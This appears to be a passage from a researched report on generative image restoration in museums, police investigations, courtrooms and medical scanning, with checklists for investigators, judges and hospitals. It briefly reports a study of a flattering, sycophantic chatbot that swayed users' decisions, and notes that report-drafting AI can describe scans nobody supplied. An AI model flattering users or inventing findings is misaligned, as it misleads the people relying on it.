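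An image generator can abstain in the image itself by leaving the blurred pixels in place, filling the gap with plain grey, or cutting out the doubtful area. If the input is a text prompt, the program can ask the user what to show.

### Labels and originals

If the museum does fill the gap, it can label the new detail and keep the damaged picture. Phone cameras make this harder, because some now generate detail before the user has seen any picture. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a number plate on which digital zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N. Earlier work stored a map of the suspect pixels with the photograph. The paper's method stores a small network in 180 KB of the file, and the user can run it to recover the picture as it was before the camera added detail.

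The recovered version is an approximation. On natural photographs, it differed from the earlier picture by an average of about 6 brightness levels out of 255, which could matter for a faint mark. Anyone who may later have to prove what the camera recorded should save the earlier picture itself.

Labels reduce the influence of generated content, but less than one might hope. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video in which an official appeared to admit taking a bribe. The table gives the share of viewers in their second experiment who judged the official guilty because of the video.

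| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

When a noise covered the confession, the share was 10.4%. Disbelief in the label does not explain the difference, because in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the official guilty. But the scenario was fictional, so some viewers may have been answering questions about a story rather than treating the video as evidence.

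The right-hand column shows that warnings also made people doubt a real video, especially when the label was wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible. A museum that labels some of its restored portraits should therefore label all of them.

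A more strongly worded warning may change people's opinions of a system more than their decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A plain notice that it was AI had no detectable effect on what they thought of it. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered their trust but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

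Inaccurate confidence figures can also mislead people. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants noticed when a system displayed too much confidence. Participants who saw the inflated figures followed the system's wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those who saw accurate figures. A museum that prints "90% certain" beside a restored eye should first check that such details are right nine times in ten.

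These experiments used videos, chats and advice rather than restored photographs, in which most of the picture may be genuine and only one detail invented. The studies of multiple completions asked viewers about variety and quality, but did not ask what they would conclude from the pictures. The museum could test this by showing visitors either one restored portrait, the same portrait with the eye area marked, or five alternatives, and asking each group whether the man wore glasses. The best display is the one that leads most visitors to say they cannot tell.

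## Applying the checks to police images and court evidence

An examiner may brighten or enlarge a picture of a suspect, a detective may use it to search a database, and a witness and a jury may see it later. Generated detail can enter at any of these stages, and the people at the next stage may not know it is there.

Some phones add generated detail before they even save a picture, as happened with the number plate on which an R became an A. An examiner should therefore find out which device and zoom setting produced a bystander's recording before treating it as the original.

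### What an examiner can do to the frames

Established forensic methods apply a fixed formula to the recorded pixels. Raising the brightness by 30 levels adds 30 to each pixel's value, and anyone can reverse this by subtracting 30 unless the pixel has reached the maximum. To enlarge a picture, the nearest-neighbour method copies each pixel into a block, while the bilinear and bicubic methods blend neighbouring pixels. Resch explains to defence lawyers in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that none of these methods draws on what other pictures look like.

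Combining several frames can reveal detail that no single frame shows. A stored average of 100, for example, fits both an even grey patch (100, 100, 100, 100) and a striped one (0, 200, 0, 200). If the pixel to the right of the patch is black and the camera moves one pixel to the right before the next frame, the new average covers the last three pixels of the patch and the black pixel. That average is 75 for the even patch and 100 for the striped one, so the second frame shows which patch was there.

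This works only if the examiner can align the frames and the face has not changed between them. The frames must also be independent of each other. Compressed video stores many frames partly as changes to other frames, so ten frames may hold much less evidence than ten independent images.

| Processing | Where the new pixel values come from | What it can add to a face |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | A formula applied to the recorded pixels | Nothing, but faint marks become easier to see |
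| Nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic enlargement | Nearby recorded pixels | Blocks or blur |
| Aligning and combining frames | Several recordings of the same face | Detail spread across the frames, and false edges if the face moved |
| Generative restoration | The recording and a learned prior | Teeth, wrinkles or a jawline that the camera never recorded |

Some programs mix the last two. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model that enlarges one poor frame using features from several others. The extra frames are real evidence and should reduce distortions of identity, but the model still generates any detail the frames don't determine, so an examiner should label the result as generated.

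### How an invented face leads to a real person

A face-recognition program converts a face into a list of numbers and looks for database photographs with similar numbers. A very blurred face may fail a quality check or match nobody closely, which warns the detective that the picture is too poor to use. A generated face is sharp, so the detective doesn't get that warning. The search then returns people who resemble the generative model's guess.

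*Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that restoration can undermine identity checks by adding false structures to surveillance faces, and that research on automatic quality scores rarely considers this problem. A high quality score is therefore no evidence that a restored face shows the right person.

The generated face also contains no new evidence about the suspect. It depends only on the blurred frame, the learned prior and some random numbers, and only the frame has any connection to the person filmed. If restoration helps a search, it does so because the recognition program works poorly on blurred images.

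Large databases make a wrong match likely. Suppose a police force searches a million photographs, and one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the submitted face to count as a match. Each search then returns ten strangers on average. If the real suspect is in the database half the time and the search finds them in 70% of those cases, about one in 30 returned faces belongs to the right person.

A prior that favours the majority changes who appears on that list. When a restoration program gives a Black suspect a white face, white strangers are likely to replace the suspect on the list. Giving a white suspect a Black face puts Black strangers on the list for a crime committed by a white person.

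A detective may then put a candidate from the search in a line-up, and the witness may pick that person, who was selected for looking like the suspect's picture. The identification looks like independent evidence, but it depends on the search result. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (Siddiqui and Rafi, 2026) cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff as consequences of unreliable face matches. There is no public evidence that police used generative enhancement in either case, so the arrests illustrate the danger of weak matches, not of invented faces.

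### Does restoration help find the right person?

The most direct test uses real security-camera footage. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, filmed people with an indoor ceiling camera and photographed them separately in good conditions. They used four programs to restore 1,581 poor-quality pictures of 130 people, then counted how often a recognition program matched each picture to the right person. Without restoration, the recognition program was right 62.6% of the time.

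| Program | As published | Retrained on artificially damaged photographs | Retrained on real camera footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% | 40.2% |

Used as published, two programs slightly increased the number of correct matches and two reduced it. The best program added about 34, which could be chance, especially since the test includes several pictures of each person, while CodeFormer reduced the number by about 78.

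Retraining on artificially damaged photographs raised the best result to 70.1%, or about 118 more correct matches than with no restoration. That gain may not carry over to an unknown suspect, because the retrained programs had probably seen other photographs of the people in the test. The training pictures cover all 223 people in the collection, although the paper describes the training and test people as separate.

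The test is also easier than a police search because everyone in it had a photograph in the database. The recognition program always returns the nearest person and cannot return "no match", so the accuracy figures do not measure how often a restored image of someone outside the database would match an innocent person.

Das and colleagues do not report results by group, which leaves the most important question for an audit unanswered. Hurtik and Sochor came closer to answering it. In their face-compression tests, the choice of program alone could greatly change the gap in recognition errors between ethnic groups. But compression starts from a clear photograph, so the results may not hold for a blurred one.

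A police force could fill this gap with its own cameras. It would film equal numbers of volunteers from each group and leave half of each group out of the database. It would then search the database with the untouched and the restored frames and count, for each group, how often the search misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns a stranger for a person who isn't.

Siddiqui and Rafi address the misses with a system that restores a face, estimates how uncertain the match is, and returns more candidates when the uncertainty is high. They use calibration pictures to set the length of the list so that it leaves out the right person at most 5% of the time. On photographs of Indian film actors, this took about ten images per search.

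The calibration includes a safety margin for chance. With 1,000 calibration pictures and 90% confidence, the margin is √(ln 10 / 2,000), or 3.4 percentage points, so the system may miss at most 1.6% of those pictures to guarantee a miss rate of no more than 5%. The guarantee holds only if the search pictures resemble the calibration pictures and the right person is in the database. It does not limit the number of innocent people in the list, and a longer list usually contains more of them.

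### Suspect pictures in Utah and Minneapolis

In September 2025, after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed at Utah Valley University, the FBI released two photographs of a person of interest. Some people found them too blurry and tried to clean them up with AI. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one of these AI-edited images on Facebook and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* explained that the picture was clearer because it was fake, and DW also rated it fake.

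According to PolitiFact, the picture still carried the watermark of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. The office later edited its post to say that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced. In its versions of the FBI pictures, Grok had also turned a US flag design into a white patch with random shapes and changed the shape of the man's sunglasses. One request for better quality produced a lookalike of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

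A simple comparison with the FBI's photographs would have exposed the altered flag and sunglasses, but no such comparison could have helped in Minneapolis, where a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent fatally shot Renee Good in January 2026. Users of the social network X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that a picture of a bare-faced man, apparently made by Grok, was circulating within hours.

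This is inpainting. The mask hid the lower face, and the visible part did not determine what was underneath. With the invented mouth and jaw covered again, any face with matching eyes and forehead fits the video.

People online then attached a name to the face. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, traced the name Steve Grove to the owner of a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, who said he had never been to Minnesota. The AI Incident Database, which carries NPR's report, lists the case as misidentification and harassment. The false name spread as a rumour, so the case shows how people used a sharp face but not how a recognition system would have handled it.

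Such pictures still appear even when police have already named the suspect. After a shooting at an Idaho restaurant in August 2026, users shared pictures of the named gunman holding a weapon. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, concluded that they were probably AI-altered. The gunman's identity was known, but AI was probably used to invent what he was doing.

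### Washington v. Puloka

The best-known court ruling on generative enhancement concerned an enhanced video that the defence wanted to use. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges after a shooting in 2021 and claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The defence hired a filmmaker, who sharpened the video with Topaz Video AI and processed it further in an Adobe program.

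The filmmaker had no forensic training. He testified that he did not know what videos the AI model had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque. The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the program had added and removed information and had altered shapes and colours. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* also records the objection that the processing made it impossible to tell which frames the phone had recorded in full and which it had predicted from others.

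On 29 March 2024, the King County Superior Court excluded the enhanced video. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* sets out the grounds:

1. A new scientific method needs general acceptance in the relevant field, under a test known as *Frye*. The court decided that the field was forensic video analysis, not film production, and that its members had neither reviewed nor accepted the method and could not reproduce it.
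2. The video did not meet the state's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful. The court found that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown".
3. The danger of unfair prejudice outweighed its value. The judge also expected it to muddle eyewitness testimony, in words that SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes, and to start a "trial within a trial" about the software.

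The jury saw the original video instead. Resch recounts that the jury convicted Puloka in May 2024 and the court sentenced him to life without parole.

The state's expert also objected that the program had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold. That is a weak argument by itself, because nearest-neighbour enlargement can add just as many pixels while only repeating what the camera recorded. The court's better reason was that nobody could establish where the program's new detail came from or how often such detail was wrong.

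The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. It also leaves room for a future tool that forensic analysts have tested and whose results they can reproduce. Resch, writing later, knew of no published US decision that approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence.

### The rules that courts apply

US federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that it is reliable. But the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

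Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by holding such output to the standards of Rule 702. After mixed public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules for the federal judiciary, presented a revised version in its May report. The party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side in advance and, ordinarily, bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof such as validation studies could replace the expert.

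According to the draft's explanatory note, a court should consider several of the same questions as an auditor: whether the training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand", whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether others can reproduce the output. For a restored face, the first question is about the choice of reference population.

Representative training data would not be enough, because even a correct prior adds details that are typical of people in general. A jury that relies on those details is treating population statistics as evidence against one person.

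The Committee did not advance the rule and decided to hear from technology experts in the autumn. The revised text would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this".

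A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with suspected deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. The rule could matter when someone has enhanced a video without disclosing it. The Committee is holding the draft because courts have seen few such disputes. In a survey reported by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges had faced one.

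Forensic guidance is stricter than these rules. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include US law-enforcement agencies, accepts the fixed enlargement formulas. Casebriefs quotes its warning that machine-learning methods can make it "challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat them accurately. SWGDE favours nearest-neighbour enlargement for small objects, partly because the visible blocks don't mislead viewers about how little the camera recorded. According to Resch, a Justice Department report of December 2024 recommends testing forensic AI tools for demographic bias and documenting their training data.

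The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and largely leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law. It classes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk, along with most systems that identify people remotely by their faces. When police run a face search on recorded footage, the Act forbids them to base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the result. It has no specific rule on software that restores faces, so how it classifies such a program depends on the program's intended use.

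### Leads, exhibits and a possible ban

The argument for allowing generative restoration in investigations is that a lead does not have to be proof. Police follow anonymous tips that are often wrong, and they can check a candidate's whereabouts before doing anything that affects the person. In the tests by Das and colleagues, a well-tuned program helped identify some people who were not identified from the untouched frames. When someone is missing and in danger, a detective may reasonably accept many false candidates to find one correct one.

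Supporters of a ban can answer that an anonymous tip does not look like a photograph. A detective or witness who has seen a sharp face may find it hard to set aside. The Utah sheriff's office published its picture with the watermark still on it. There is also no evidence yet on which groups the false candidates would come from.

The case for banning restored faces is strong wherever someone would take the face for a likeness, as in public appeals, line-ups and exhibits. It is weaker for database searches whose results are treated only as tips, but even there the gains are too modest and inconsistent to justify routine use. A police force should first show on its own footage that searches with restored images find more of the right people than searches with the original frames, without leading officers to more innocent people in any group.

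### A checklist

An investigator should:

1. Keep the original file with its metadata, and work on a copy.
2. Try fixed-formula adjustments and real frame combination first. Log the software, version, settings and every attempt, including those that failed.
3. Search with the least processed usable frame. If policy allows a generated face, generate several, search with each, and drop the lead if the top candidate changes. Agreement proves little, since some programs return nearly the same guess every time.
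4. Find evidence that does not depend on the picture before arranging a line-up or an arrest.
5. Tell prosecutors and the defence that a generated face was part of the search.

An expert should:

6. Look for undisclosed enhancement, such as waxy skin, tattoos that change between frames, or clear teeth in a mouth that was a blur. Their absence doesn't prove that the video is untouched.
7. Shrink or mask the processed picture again and compare it with the original. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match does not confirm the added detail.
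8. List each feature that matters to the case, such as a scar or a weapon, and state whether the camera recorded it.
9. Report error rates by group from footage of similar quality, and name the population whose proportions the program learned.

A judge should ask:

10. Is the original available, and can the jury decide the point from it?
11. Would the disputed detail still be there without the learned prior? If not, the picture should not go to the jury as a record of what happened.
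12. Can the opposing expert run the same software and get the same result?
13. Did any witness see a generated face before making an identification?

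## Applying the checks to medical scans

Hospitals often collect incomplete scans on purpose, whereas police footage is usually incomplete by accident. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, which range from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and collects them in groups called lines. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) explains that hardware limits how fast a scanner can record lines, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer of them. A scan accelerated fourfold records a quarter of the lines. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions. A hospital can reduce the radiation by using fewer directions, which leaves gaps in the data, or weaker beams, which add noise.

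Reconstruction software turns these measurements into a picture, and newer programs use a learned prior to supply what is missing. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 80 such devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Most of the training scans may come from healthy people, from adults or from one manufacturer's scanners, so the skew may concern disease or anatomy as much as race. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) distinguishes loss, when a true feature disappears from the image, from leakage, when the image shows a feature the patient does not have. Loss can delay treatment, and leakage can lead to unnecessary tests.

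### Adding and removing tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that the mix of training images can directly determine whether a generated image contains a tumour. They trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI image, FLAIR, into another, T1-weighted. They used 1,700 synthetic image slices, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training examples from 0% to 100% and trained three kinds of network at each of 11 shares.

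CycleGAN learns from two collections of images that do not show the same patients. Half the FLAIR images always showed tumours. When none of the T1 images did, the network removed tumours, because it could not match the T1 collection any other way. When every T1 image showed a tumour, the network added tumours to healthy brains. Between these extremes, the more T1 images showed tumours, the more test images a separate classifier labelled as showing one.

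The other two kinds learned from matched pairs. A conditional GAN produced steadier classifications, but tumours in its images still grew or shrank with the share of tumour images in the training data. A network trained only to minimise pixel differences was the least affected. It failed on tumours when its training data contained none, but it could translate healthy brains after training only on tumour images, probably because those images also contain healthy tissue.

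The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the added and missing tumours were clearly visible. The experiment was deliberately extreme, and it translated complete images instead of reconstructing them from a scanner's measurements. Those measurements would limit some, but not all, of what a reconstruction program can change.

### Separating the measurements from the prior

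*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits each image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that the scanner cannot detect. Suppose a scanner measures only the average brightness of two neighbouring points in the brain. The true values are 60 on the left and 100 on the right, where there is a small lesion, so the scanner records 80. A program then reconstructs the two values as 90 and 80.

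| | Left and right points | Measured part | Undetected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tissue | 60, 100 | 80, 80 | −20, +20 |
| Reconstruction | 90, 80 | 85, 85 | +5, −5 |
| Error | +30, −20 | +5, +5 | +25, −25 |

An auditor can find the error in the measured part without knowing the true tissue values, because the reconstruction averages 85 and the scanner recorded an average of 80. Subtracting 5 from each point corrects this error. The result, 85 and 75, passes the consistency check but still makes the lesion darker than its surroundings. That remaining error comes from the prior, and an auditor can find it only by comparing the result with a complete scan.

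Bhadra and colleagues call a picture of such errors a hallucination map. Their definition leaves out any point where the program added nothing to the undetected part, so a reconstruction of 80 and 80 would contain no hallucination of this kind, even though the lesion has disappeared. An auditor has to look for missing findings as well as invented ones.

Real measurements contain noise, so the researchers also count very weakly measured components as undetected. They trained a network on 2,500 adult brain images and tested it with a third of the usual data. On adults, the network produced fewer errors of this kind than two methods that had not learned from other images. On children with epilepsy, the network lost that advantage and produced false structures. The children's scans came from different scanners, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of age.

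Hospitals may find this analysis hard to run. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, point out that it needs the raw measurements and the sensitivity of each receiver coil, which reconstruction systems built into commercial scanners do not export.

### False structures in the fastMRI challenge

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, eight groups reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the lines of raw scan data. The organisers had deleted the other lines from complete scans, so they could compare the reconstructions with the originals. Six radiologists then judged how well the best entries showed disease.

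One entry contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another, made from an eighth of the lines, blurred the edges of a mass and contained a bright streak that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. A third, from a part of the contest that used other manufacturers' scanners, had a false groove or vessel. Some programs also turned an abnormality into a normal-looking groove or vessel, which is especially dangerous because nothing in the picture would prompt a second look.

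These pictures had high scores for structural similarity (SSIM), so the score did not reveal the false structures. SSIM was still useful for ranking programs, since the finalist with the highest score also received the radiologists' best rating in 16 of 18 cases. Several radiologists said they would not accept any of the pictures made from an eighth of the lines.

Mai and colleagues calculate how little an average score changes when a lesion disappears. For pixel accuracy (PSNR), the change in decibels is

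10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

where f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is the squared error inside the lesion divided by the squared error elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 millimetres across, occupies 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the error there is 100 times as large as elsewhere, the score changes by only 0.03 decibels. The calculation shows that an average score can miss such an error, but not how often programs make one.

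### Small tumours and unfamiliar anatomy

In *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*, Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to real brain tumours when scans are reconstructed by programs that learned only from tumour-free images. Eight diffusion and flow-based programs (flow models also turn noise into pictures) reconstructed scans of 60 patients from a quarter of the lines. Detection software then compared each result with an estimate of the same brain without a tumour.

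A prior can weaken a lesion even in components that the scanner measured. In a simple model, if a component varies between healthy people r times as much as the noise does, the reconstruction keeps r / (1 + r) of the lesion's difference from normal. It keeps 80% when r = 4 and half when r = 1. The researchers also tested a remedy called anchoring, which fixes the well-measured components at their measured values and lets the model generate the rest.

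The table gives the share of tumours detected when the software raised one false alarm for every four slices, averaged over the eight programs.

| Tumour diameter | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 11–23 mm | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| 23–34 mm | 30.1% | 43.0% |
| 34–45 mm | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| 45 mm or more | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| All | 38.8% | 47.5% |

Without anchoring, the programs kept 89–93% of the tumours' contrast on average, so they did not simply erase the missed tumours. Much of the difficulty was in estimating the healthy brain. When the researchers used the true image and the experts' tumour outlines to make that estimate, detection rose to 67.4% without anchoring and 82.2% with it. No radiologist read the pictures, and the researchers simulated the measurements from finished images, so the percentages are not estimates of how many tumours a hospital would miss.

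The anchored version found more tumours, but a buyer who compared only SSIM would have rejected it. Anchoring lowered the average SSIM from 0.950 to 0.804, largely because it kept measurement noise in the empty background.

Unfamiliar anatomy can produce cruder errors. In *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025), a diffusion model trained on brains often added brain-like folds to images of knees. Few hospitals would use a brain model on knees, but a milder version of the same error could occur when surgery has changed a patient's anatomy.

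Software can help find false structures when a complete scan is available. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes a tool that compares small patches of a reconstruction with the original. In a CT picture made from 36 directions, it flagged a smoothed inner bowel wall and false dark bands, which the researchers confirmed with a medical officer. At a more lenient setting, it flagged nothing. An auditor should therefore try such a tool on known errors first. *HalluGen* (2025) provides suitable brain images, based on 1,450 slices, with false patches inserted at recorded places.

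### Differences by sex, age and race

Wohlrapp and colleagues tested whether reconstruction makes diagnosis less equal across groups. They simulated low-dose chest X-rays and accelerated brain scans, restored them with a conventional network, a GAN and a diffusion model, and passed the results to diagnostic AI. For classification, they compared error rates among people with the same diagnosis, so a disease being more common in one group would not by itself create a gap.

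The gap between the sexes grew by a median of 24%, but it started small, averaging about 5 percentage points. In the X-ray tests, which covered 12 findings and three programs, the sex gap grew significantly in 8 of the 36 combinations and shrank significantly in none. The age gap changed in 12 combinations, shrinking in 8 of those 12. There were no significant changes by race in the main analysis, but the estimates were imprecise, and some changes were significant when the researchers left out very small groups. The brain scans showed no significant changes. The GAN and the diffusion model shifted the gaps slightly less than the conventional network did.

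Du, Xue and colleagues (2023) found larger differences in picture quality in an earlier study, *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. They trained a conventional network on a collection of brain scans and measured a PSNR gap of 2.0 decibels between young and older adults. After they balanced the training data by age and sex, the gap was 2.1 decibels. The collection included both healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease, and brain volume falls with age, so the gap may come from disease or anatomy rather than from the number of older people in the training data.

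Neither study matched patients by scanner, so the differences might not persist after accounting for both scanner and disease. Suppose a program preserves 90% of lesions on a hospital's new scanner and 70% on its old one, regardless of the patient's group. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B use the new scanner, the program preserves 86% of A's lesions and 74% of B's, even though there is no gap between patients who use the same scanner. Retraining the program on more members of B would not close the overall gap, but giving both groups equal access to the new scanner would.

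### What shorter scans and lower doses offer

Short scans are easier on patients, leave less time for movement to blur the picture and let a hospital scan more people. Some reader studies have found that shortening scans does little harm to diagnosis. Mai and colleagues describe one in which two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain examination with a ten-minute one. They agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases. They preferred the fast pictures for their lack of motion blur and the slow ones for their lower noise.

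In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the software may not have been responsible. With one disagreement in 66 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be about 8%. A study this size also has too few tiny lesions to show that the fast scan can safely be used to look for them.

Muckley and colleagues cite a study that found knee scans accelerated fourfold and reconstructed with a learned method interchangeable with standard scans. That result may not apply to brains or to higher accelerations. In another study that Mai and colleagues review, readers judged 65 of 69 brain scans accelerated up to 14-fold good enough for possible screening, but full diagnosis required slower scans.

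A favourable quality score is weaker evidence. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026), readers gave the accelerated pictures a higher overall score than standard ones in one set of scans (4.8 against 4.5) and a lower score in another (4.0 against 4.4), though the second difference was not statistically significant. These scores do not measure whether readers found the same strokes in both kinds of picture.

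Making scans clearer can also change the measurements taken from them. *Impact of AIR™ Recon DL on magnetic resonance imaging-based quantitative brain structure* tested a commercial program on 74 healthy adults. The program reduced noise but made the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, measure about 4% larger than with conventional reconstruction. A hospital that switched to this program between a patient's two scans could therefore miss real shrinkage.

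The X-ray tests by Wohlrapp and colleagues are encouraging for lowering radiation doses. The diagnostic AI's average performance varied by only about 1% across the simulated doses. Performance fell slightly more on subtle findings, with the score for lung lesions dropping from 0.79 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Because an AI read simulated images in these tests, they cannot replace a study in which radiologists read real low-dose scans.

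### What regulators ask for

According to Mai and colleagues, guiding principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, call for data that represent the intended patients and test data that are independent of training data. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence suited to a device's intended purpose, and the AI Act adds accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Mai and colleagues interpret such rules to mean that an average image score cannot support a claim about detecting small lesions, but the principles they describe set no maximum rate of missed lesions.

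Many devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) examined one program cleared this way. Five raters scored 36 pairs of standard and accelerated scans for overall quality, with attention to diagnostic usefulness and artefacts. A hospital that needs to detect tiny strokes should ask the manufacturer for results on such strokes, even if the product is cleared and scores well for overall quality.

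### An acceptance test

A hospital can run the following test before it adopts a program, and again after an update or a change of scanner.

1. Define the use. List the body parts, patients and scanners, the lesions that the program must preserve, and their smallest important size.

2. Select complete scans that contain those lesions. Include children, people with implants and people who have had surgery if the hospital treats them. Public collections may not be enough. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies and found none that used a dataset curated for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain.

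3. Insert lesions that are too rare to collect. MRI measurements are approximately linear, so the tester can simulate the lesion's own signal and add it to the patient's raw data: A(x + lesion) + noise = y + A(lesion). The simulation should use a finer grid than the reconstruction, as Tricard and colleagues did for CT, because identical grids make the test too easy. Keep the unaltered scan to check for invented lesions.

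4. Vary the undersampling or dose. Try two-, four-, six- and eightfold acceleration, for example, and find where small lesions start to disappear. Then confirm the chosen setting with scans that the machine actually recorded at that speed, since deleting lines from a complete scan may not reproduce every effect of fast scanning.

5. Check each reconstruction against the raw data, and reject any that differ by more than the noise allows.

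6. Score detection. Radiologists should mark lesions without knowing which scans are accelerated, with several weeks between two versions of the same case. Count lesions that they found only on the complete scan and false ones that they marked only on the fast scan. Report SSIM separately. If an AI model drafts the report, confirm that it received the image, because such models can describe scans that nobody supplied.

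7. Report misses by lesion size, scanner, sex, age and race, where the hospital has those records. If readers miss none of 59 lesions, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If they miss none of 10, the true rate could still be about 26%, so a group with only 10 lesions has not passed.

8. Set the rule for repeating a scan before treating the first patient. For MRI, staff could record the standard sequence while the patient is still in the scanner if the consistency check fails, the patient falls outside the tested range, or symptoms strongly suggest a lesion that the fast scan does not show. They should also repeat it if a finding that would change treatment appears in only some of several reconstructions. Agreement between reconstructions is not enough to skip the repeat. In the tests by Tricard and colleagues, one program's 90% ranges contained the true value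 of well-measured components only 32% of the time. Conformal calibration can correct such ranges on average, but not for each patient. A second CT scan adds radiation, so a radiologist should first reconstruct the same data conventionally and consider whether ultrasound or MRI could answer the question.
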